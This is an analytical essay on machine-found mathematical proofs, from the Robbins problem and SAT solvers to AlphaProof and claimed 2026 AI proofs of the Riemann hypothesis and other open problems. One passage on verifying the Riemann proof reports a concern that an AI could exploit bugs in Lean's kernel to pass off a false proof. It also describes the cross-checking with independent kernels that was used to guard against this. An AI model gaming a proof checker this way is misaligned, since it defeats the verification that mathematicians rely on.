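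The search was possible only because EQP skipped most of the available combinations. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which one of EQP's rules cut the number of ways to match two expressions from 1,044,569 to 139. In theory, the rule could have made EQP miss a proof.

The solution works for any x. Let u be n(x + n(x)). Then C is x + x + x + u, and D is x + u. Hales prints the whole argument as eight numbered lines of substitutions, which a patient reader can follow by hand. The year before, another program had appeared to prove the conjecture, but only because of a memory error. McCune had a second prover reconstruct EQP's result in full detail, and a very simple program then checked every step.

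According to Hurd, this was the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Robbins equation* adds that every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's.

The result counts against the view that the best people are close to the limit. The proof was short enough for people to find, yet several able mathematicians had decades to look for it and didn't find it. But EQP may have succeeded through speed rather than better judgement, since it probably tried vastly more substitutions than any of them. The problem also suited a computer unusually well. A mailing-list post from the time, *breakthrough in AI*, places the problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic. Twelve years later, in 2008, Hales still called the result "almost an isolated example" and put the general level of fully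 automatic proof at undergraduate homework.

### Satisfiability solving

Mathematicians can rewrite many questions as a list of conditions on variables, each either true or false. A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that looks for values that meet all the conditions, or proves that no such values exist.

For example, is it possible to split the numbers 1 to 5 into two groups so that neither group contains numbers a, b and c with a + b = c? (Here a and b may be the same number.) Let x₁ be true if 1 is in the first group and false if it is in the second, and likewise for the other numbers. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the numbers 1, 4 and 5 must not all be together, which gives two conditions:

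(x₁ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₁ or not x₄ or not x₅)

The first condition fails only if all three numbers are in the second group, and the other fails only if all three are in the first group. The sums 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5 give similar conditions.

There are 32 ways to split the numbers 1 to 5 into two groups, but a solver doesn't need to try them all. The groups are interchangeable, so it can put 1 in the first group. Then 2 must go in the second group, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must go in the first, because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 and 5 must both go in the second group, because 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5. But that puts 2, 3 and 5 together, and 2 + 3 = 5, so no split works. In larger problems the solver often has to guess a value. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a condition that rules out the combination of values that caused it.

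The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is the same puzzle with a² + b² = c² in place of a + b = c. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A computer can check a valid split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that none exists for 7,825, they had to rule out about 10²³⁵⁵ possibilities. They divided the problem into a million parts and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days, or 35,000 hours of processor time. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

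Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, though the last step is easy to understand. In every valid split of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since

5180² + 5865² = 625² + 7800² = 7825²

there is nowhere to put 7,825. The difficulty lies in showing that those four numbers have no other choice. In a proof this long, checking can also take more work than finding. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second solution that took 508 days of processor time, while a formally verified checker needed 2,608 days to confirm it.

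Keller's conjecture, from 1930, is that if equal cubes fill a space without gaps or overlaps, at least two must share a complete face. By 2002 mathematicians knew that this was true in up to six dimensions and false in eight or more. They had reduced the seven-dimensional case to a question about a network of 279,936 points, each with seven whole-number coordinates from 0 to 5. Two points are linked if they differ in at least two coordinates, and by exactly 3 in at least one of them. The conjecture is false in seven dimensions only if the network contains 128 points that are all linked to one another.

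Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, turned this into a satisfiability problem with 39,424 variables and about 200,000 conditions, and a solver proved that no such set of points exists. With general methods for skipping equivalent cases, the solver would have needed a few years of processor time. The team first proved by hand that they could fix most coordinates of three points in advance, then wrote programs to remove many of the remaining duplicates. This reduced the time to 43 hours. They also solved two larger versions of the problem so that their result would depend on less of the earlier mathematics. The proof for the largest is 224 gigabytes.

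These proofs depend mainly on scale, since hundreds of processors worked on separate parts of the same problem. Better judgement also saved a lot of work, but much of that judgement came from people. In the Pythagorean problem, Heule and colleagues hand-tuned the rules for dividing up the work, which cut the estimated time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. Unlike in the Robbins case, nobody knows whether a short proof exists that people could have found.

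### Programs that learn to prove

Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works much like AlphaZero but searches for proofs in Lean instead of chess moves. A language model reads the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how many more are needed. A search then tries the most promising suggestions in Lean. When a step splits a goal into several parts that must all be proved, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

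AlphaProof first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean, and after that it learned mainly from its own attempts. Unlike a chess program, which can always start from the same position, a prover needs new problems to practise on, so another language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. Whenever Lean confirmed a proof or disproof, its steps became training data. Learning from its own attempts took as much computation as 4,000 of Google's AI chips do in 20 days, and translating the problems took slightly more.

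Training made the search much more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. The quality of the search improved, as it does when a chess engine gets a better policy network, although some of the computation moved into training.

More computation per problem also helped, but with diminishing returns. The table gives results on problems from Olympiads and the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

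| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computation in the last row as in the first, and solved about twice as many problems. The extra training in the last two rows focuses on one hard problem at a time. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trains on them until it can solve the original.

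At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. One of AlphaProof's three was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Together the programs scored 28 out of 42 points, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). That was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

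However, AlphaProof worked under quite different conditions from the students. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each one it solved. The students were much faster, since contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. Many of them would probably have scored higher with three days per problem.

In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the time limit of four and a half hours and scored 35 points, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, so the Olympiad's graders marked them. The model explored several lines of thought in parallel, but Luong and Lockhart don't say how much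 computation this took.

An experimental OpenAI model got the same score under similar conditions, though Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not officially entered. Both models failed the sixth problem, as did 569 of the 630 students, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). The problem was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements, as were both problems AlphaProof had failed to solve a year earlier. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* reports that the best students had perfect scores.

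The models had therefore matched strong students without overtaking the best ones. The Olympiad couldn't have shown much more than that. Its contestants are still at school and the maximum score is 42 points, so a machine with a perfect score would only have tied with the best teenagers. Its problems also all have known solutions, and to do better than the best mathematicians, a machine would have to solve problems that they had not.

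## What did machines prove in 2026?

In 2026 AI systems settled dozens of questions that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most of the major results came between September and December, from unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many have formal proofs that Lean has checked, so there is little doubt that they are correct, even where nobody yet understands the argument.

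### From minor problems to fluid flow

Before 2026, AI systems had solved only a few open problems, mostly minor ones among the many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, an introduction to a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, notes that it was difficult to tell how much these results mattered or how hard people had tried to solve the problems.

In May an AI system disproved a much better-known conjecture by Erdős about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. If the points form a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each point has twelve, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25, which gives about 6n pairs. Still finer grids can give more pairs per point, but the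 number grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The AI system showed that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the unit distance problem as an example of the significant contributions that AI systems had made on their own by July.

In 2026 an AI model also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns formulas that move every point of a space. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) moves every point of the plane, and (x, y) → (x − y², y) moves every point back. According to the conjecture, a formula made of polynomials always has a reverse formula, also made of polynomials, if it stretches areas or volumes by the same factor everywhere.

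Around the start of August, OpenAI's then-unreleased model Astra solved ten major open problems. The newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* argues that money probably could not have bought many more results from people, because there are few good mathematicians and training more takes many years.

In September OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can break down within a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

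*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of the work. Several groups of AI agents explored different variants of the problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a solution after 88 hours and needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. During the search, the agents also proved a result about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, and OpenAI gave that result to the agents to use in their later work.

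The human contribution to this result is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for unpublished research. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether their private sessions had informed OpenAI's work. If they had, the agents did not start from published mathematics alone, and the result is weaker evidence of what the agents can do without people.

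On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published their own proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even with no outside force, which the September result presumably allowed. Together with Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blow-up for the Euler equations. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both proofs relied heavily on AI and that both have Lean versions. People can already read the Euler proof, but Tao says the Navier–Stokes proof still needs a proper write-up. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that experts expected, in which a computer first finds an approximate solution and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact one lies close to it.

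### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in all. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the release as it stood four days later. The categories in the table overlap, and the first two rows use OpenAI's own count.

| Status on 10 October | Share of the 372 problems | Approximate number |
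|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 63% | 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | 100 |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 |
| Proof repaired after release | 4% | 14 |
| Proof withdrawn | 1% | 3 |

机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese survey of the release, reports that about 60% of the results have some Lean code, so for many problems OpenAI had formalised only part of the argument. Two results on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, had no Lean code.

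There were only three withdrawals in four days, but hardly anyone had had time to read the papers. The later record is better evidence of the value of formal proofs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof but none that had one. But in October, nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

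An advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten recommended the release. OpenAI chose the problems and published its prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the model received on the rest.

The most surprising result concerns prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann studied them in 1859 with the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

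Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The points where the extended function equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. The zeros that matter all have real parts between 0 and 1, and these real parts are symmetric around 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all equal 1/2.

In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip where these zeros could lie. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a region along the strip's edges that gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, just as they use the zeta function to study primes in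 general.

If no zero of the zeta function has a real part above θ, then the number of primes up to x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^θ. There are about 10³⁸ primes up to 10⁴⁰. With θ = 7/8, the prediction can be wrong by up to about 10³⁵, or one part in a thousand. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, θ is 1/2 and the error is at most about 10²⁰. We would expect an error of about that size if each number were prime by chance, with a probability that falls slowly as the numbers get larger.

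The Lean statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so a trick would be hard to hide in it. Outsiders have repeated the check. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". OpenAI did not obtain the result with the procedure it used for most of the other problems, which suggests that this one took much more computation.

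Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method for deciding whether equations like y² = x³ − 2 have whole-number solutions. This one does, with x = 3 and y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no single method works for every such equation. OpenAI's model extended this result to solutions that can be fractions, in a 62-page proof. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

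The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. It concerns puzzles of the following kind. Give A, B and C each a number from 0 to 2, counting in a circle so that 2 + 1 = 0, and try to obey these three rules:

B = A + 1, C = B + 1, A = C + 1

The choice A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 obeys all of them. If the last rule is A = C instead, no choice obeys more than two. When all the rules of such a puzzle can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because choosing one number fixes the others. Khot conjectured that the puzzles become extremely hard when even a few rules must fail, so that with enough numbers to choose from, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which only 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, including finding the shortest round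 trip.

The conjecture matters because it implies that many approximate methods are already as good as a fast method can be. For example, a known method splits any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no person had understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. On her first reading, she found that the new proof used a strange new recursive construction and that the release also contained direct proofs for the conjecture's main applications.

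### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to Dirichlet L-functions. One week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof came as a four-page note and a large amount of Lean code, with no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Aaronson puts the code at 17.4 million lines.

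Alpöge says he contributed the starting point and Claude did most of the later work. In early October he began to combine two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude was mostly ahead of him. Part of the proof is in a branch of number theory he says he knows little about.

The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov found an upper limit on the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation can have at most 1,000 solutions. The limit falls to 100 if the polynomial has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ has at x = 3, because each solution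 then accounts for ten of the 1,000 zeros.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros. The new proof creates one with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Applying many lifts in a row has an effect like repeating the zero many times. Claude proposed using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge said this step would most astonish other mathematicians.

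Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but Claude's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem was that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge decided it would be wrong to post the document and released only the Lean code. He says he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof, and he expects others to find far shorter arguments.

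Checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but this one took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the communities that maintain Lean and its standard library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement of the hypothesis and the proof were correct. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before Alpöge used it. Dozens of people ran his code and got the same result, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was identical to Mathlib's statement.

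The remaining worry was a possible flaw in Lean itself. Aaronson pointed out that bugs in its kernel had previously allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could exploit such a bug. The communities therefore ran the proof through several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, as long as set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

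Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results behind them.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original's length, and six kernels accepted it. Another edition of about 300,000 lines is easier to read.

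In late November there was still no proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide, but it covers only the zeta function and relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. Tao expects that understanding the proof will take some time. After a first look, he thinks the proof uses the full power of the Langlands program, a large web of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

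Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, written under the name Persiflage (2026). He argues that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, that this is no longer true, and that throwing a correct proof away would have helped nobody. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books. When a reader objected, he agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

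### Masullo's manuscript

A human proof of the generalised hypothesis may also be coming, though this is far from certain. Alessandro Masullo began working on one as a graduate student under Conrad and has spent about twelve years on it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published Masullo's 940-page draft. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the draft was "all human, with no AI", and that Conrad had studied it for months and it looked good so far. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to finish it.

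The draft is not a proof in its present form. About eight hours after its release, mathematicians who had read it with the help of AI reported problems, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), a Chinese news report. An important calculation may be wrong, and another step does not follow. The part meant to reach the final conclusion contains only placeholder text, and the central theorem is missing. Masullo says the mathematics is complete and only the writing remains, but he also says he knew of many errors and had expected to spend about a year correcting them. As of 25 November, Conrad said the manuscript was undergoing major revision.

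Calegari doubts that the approach will work. He had heard rumours since about 2017 that Masullo claimed to have proved this and several other famous conjectures. But Calegari has never met Masullo and warns readers not to give his own opinion much weight. He also doesn't take the AI-generated criticism at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. If Masullo succeeds, he will have shown that a person could reach the result without a machine, which would matter for the ceiling thesis, but it would not be evidence that people can do so as quickly as a machine.

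### What computers can't do quickly

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P≠NP conjecture. OpenAI published another proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the question is about two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the top row of the table is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, they are

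determinant = ad − bc  
permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up one product for every way of choosing a number from each row without using a column twice. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

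Both companies' systems proved this, with slightly different lower limits on the number of steps:

Anthropic: exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))  
OpenAI: exp(c × (log n)^(5/4)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/4))

Here c is a positive constant, which may differ between the two. Both exponents on n grow without bound, although very slowly, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰. Anthropic's limit is higher for large tables. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number actually needed could still be far above both limits. Both proofs have Lean versions. Aaronson's first impression was that they use similar techniques. The material he discusses doesn't show how much guidance people gave either system.

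One way to study the question is to ask how large a determinant must be to equal the permanent of a table with n rows. Before October, mathematicians could prove only that the determinant's size must grow at least as fast as n². The October release raised this lower bound to n³, and the November proofs showed that the size must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

OpenAI's next result, on 24 November, settled how fast a computer can multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The usual method takes n³ multiplications, or eight for two-by-two tables. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven. He extended his method to larger tables by repeatedly splitting them into quarters, which lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it further.

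| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen's method | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

The October result showed that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and the November result showed that no method can have a lower one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the November result more shocking. Many of his colleagues had been confident that the true exponent was 2, the lowest possible, since the answer alone contains n² numbers. He had expected any proof of a higher limit to be almost as hard as proving P≠NP.

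This is one of the rare cases in which mathematicians know both the best human result and a limit that applies to everyone. People had brought the exponent down from 3 to 2.37, and the limit is 2.25. Half a century of work had brought them most of the way, but they had neither reached the limit nor known where it was. (The exponent ignores fixed costs, so the new method may not be faster for tables of practical size.)

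By late November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had also shown that one problem is easier than assumed. They refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the number of steps needed to solve the satisfiability problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson then lowered his confidence in P≠NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the proofs about VP and VNP. The argument from hardness to a human-level ceiling relies on such beliefs about what no reasoner can do quickly, and at least one widely used belief turned out to be false.

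Researchers outside the companies also made discoveries with public models. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method for linking all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either took very slightly longer or depended on random choices. The three write that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they checked and simplified them.

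### A five-page counterexample

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The five-page paper is signed by Claude. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed several proof checkers.

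The invariant subspace problem is about transformations that respect addition and scaling. Doubling all horizontal distances in the plane and tripling all vertical ones moves most lines through the origin, but maps the horizontal axis into itself. A quarter turn maps no line through the origin into itself unless coordinates can be complex numbers. With complex coordinates, every such transformation of a space with at least two but finitely many dimensions maps some smaller space into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this is also true in Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions, for transformations that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Claude constructed such a transformation that maps no smaller space into itself.

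An expert can read five pages in a day, but nobody could read 17 million lines of code in a year. Some of the hardest open problems did not need enormous proofs. As with the Robbins problem, solved in 1996, people had overlooked an argument short enough to write by hand, although a short argument can still depend on a great deal of earlier theory.

### Counting the famous problems

Lists of striking results can mislead because they leave out the problems that remain open. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved by early December. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any one of those years was four, so the recent pace is about sixteen times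 that of the best earlier year.

The count also gives little support to the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single objects that settle a question. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

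Counting mentions avoids having to judge which problems are important, but it measures fame more than difficulty. It favours old problems, problems with memorable names, and fields that publish many papers. The Riemann hypothesis ranks high partly because hundreds of papers assume it is true, whether or not their authors ever tried to prove it. Closely related problems can also be resolved together, as the ordinary and generalised Riemann hypotheses were, so the 32 resolved problems may represent fewer than 32 separate breakthroughs. And because AI companies have a strong incentive to work on famous problems, the resolution rate for less famous ones may be lower.

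ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead. Language models compare the problems in pairs, and a statistical model combines the results into a single ranking. This avoids the bias towards large fields, but the models may make the same mistakes about what matters, and ProofAtlas warns that the ranking does not represent expert consensus. By this measure too, machines have solved many leading problems. The October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500.

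## Do the machine proofs show speed, scale or better reasoning?

Speed alone can't explain the 2026 proofs, because specialists had already put more thought into many of the problems than the models did. Scale explains more of the models' lead. OpenAI used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a language model is trained on more mathematics than any one person could read. Some proofs also seem to contain ideas that people had missed. It is hard to say how many do, because the companies have published little about their failures or their staff's contributions.

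### Three hours and several decades

OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

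Comparing steps instead of hours helps separate better reasoning from speed. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so each result took the equivalent of 750,000 to 15 million words. At the speed of speech, about 150 words a minute, a person would need between 80 and 1,700 hours to think that many words, or two weeks to ten months of full-time work. The comparison is crude, since much mathematical thought isn't in words and a model does an enormous amount of arithmetic for each token. But specialists have spent far longer than ten months on the best-known problems in the release. Dana Moshkovitz alone had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. The comparison may be different for obscure problems, because perhaps nobody had ever spent ten months on them.

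Mathematicians would probably have solved some of these problems soon anyway. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been getting close to solving one, about what shallow quantum circuits can compute. In another, people had already narrowed an unknown exponent from between 2 and 6 to between 3 and 4, and the model's proof put it at almost exactly 4. The mathematician Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, had already noticed in August that some AI results had a "last mile" flavour, completing the solution to a problem after deep recent work by other people.

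Other problems looked much further from being solved. The computer scientist Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. More time doesn't help much if researchers expect the wrong answer. Aaronson and a colleague had posed a question in 2007 about building quantum operations, and the model's answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. Quanta Magazine reports that Levent Alpöge used AI to find an object that mathematicians had struggled to find, arguably because an influential 1996 paper said it couldn't exist. That paper now appears to be wrong. One person told the magazine that without AI, "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer."

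The closest thing to a test is Alessandro Masullo's attempt to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI, which has taken him about twelve years. About ninety people and their coding agents have since translated his draft into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. Masullo may still find a way round this, but his draft doesn't yet show that twelve years were enough.

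Suppose mathematicians would have proved the Unique Games Conjecture by 2046. That would support Deutsch's view that people can reach whatever machines reach, but it wouldn't mean the machine's only advantage was speed, because the mathematicians would have needed decades of extra thought to find the proof that the model found in a few million words.

### Success rates and the cost of failure

OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and the 372 in the October release are 9.3% of them. The model fully solved 5.9% of the total, and 3.9% had a complete Lean proof by 10 October. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that the company hadn't shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of 4,000 gives a rough failure rate, but it doesn't show how many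 times the model tried each problem.

Leech and colleagues put the cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. That figure covers three hours of computation "per result" and probably leaves out the failures. If the three hours included them, the model would have spent only about 17 minutes on each of the 4,000 problems. The table shows how much the failures could matter.

| Time spent on each failed problem | Hours per released result | Cost per released result |
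|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3 | $100–$1,000 |
| 3 hours | 32 | $1,100–$11,000 |
| 30 hours | 296 | $10,000–$100,000 |

The last row could be the most realistic, because an agent that stops when it finds a proof runs longest on the problems it never solves. Counting only fully solved problems would raise each figure in the lower two rows by about 60%. Counting failures makes the results perhaps a hundred times as expensive, but still cheap by the standards of human research, since $100,000 would pay for a mathematician for only a year or so.

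The earlier announcements have the same gap. OpenAI's August results cost less than $2,000 each, but the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the results as "a selection of ten". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success but hadn't spent a lot on each one (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

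A success rate of 9.3% doesn't show whether more attempts would solve more problems. If every problem gave the model the same 9.3% chance, a second run at the 3,628 failures would solve about 337 more, and after 24 runs the model would have solved 90% of the list. Its results would depend on how many attempts OpenAI could pay for. If the model could instead solve 372 of the problems reliably and had no chance with the others, repeating the run would add nothing.

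The second case is probably closer to the truth. Litt points out that different companies' models keep solving the same problems. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and two of them said that AI had found the proof. OpenAI replicated Anthropic's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results. If success were mostly luck, different models would succeed on different problems. However, some of the replications came after the first announcement, and knowing that a problem can be solved helps.

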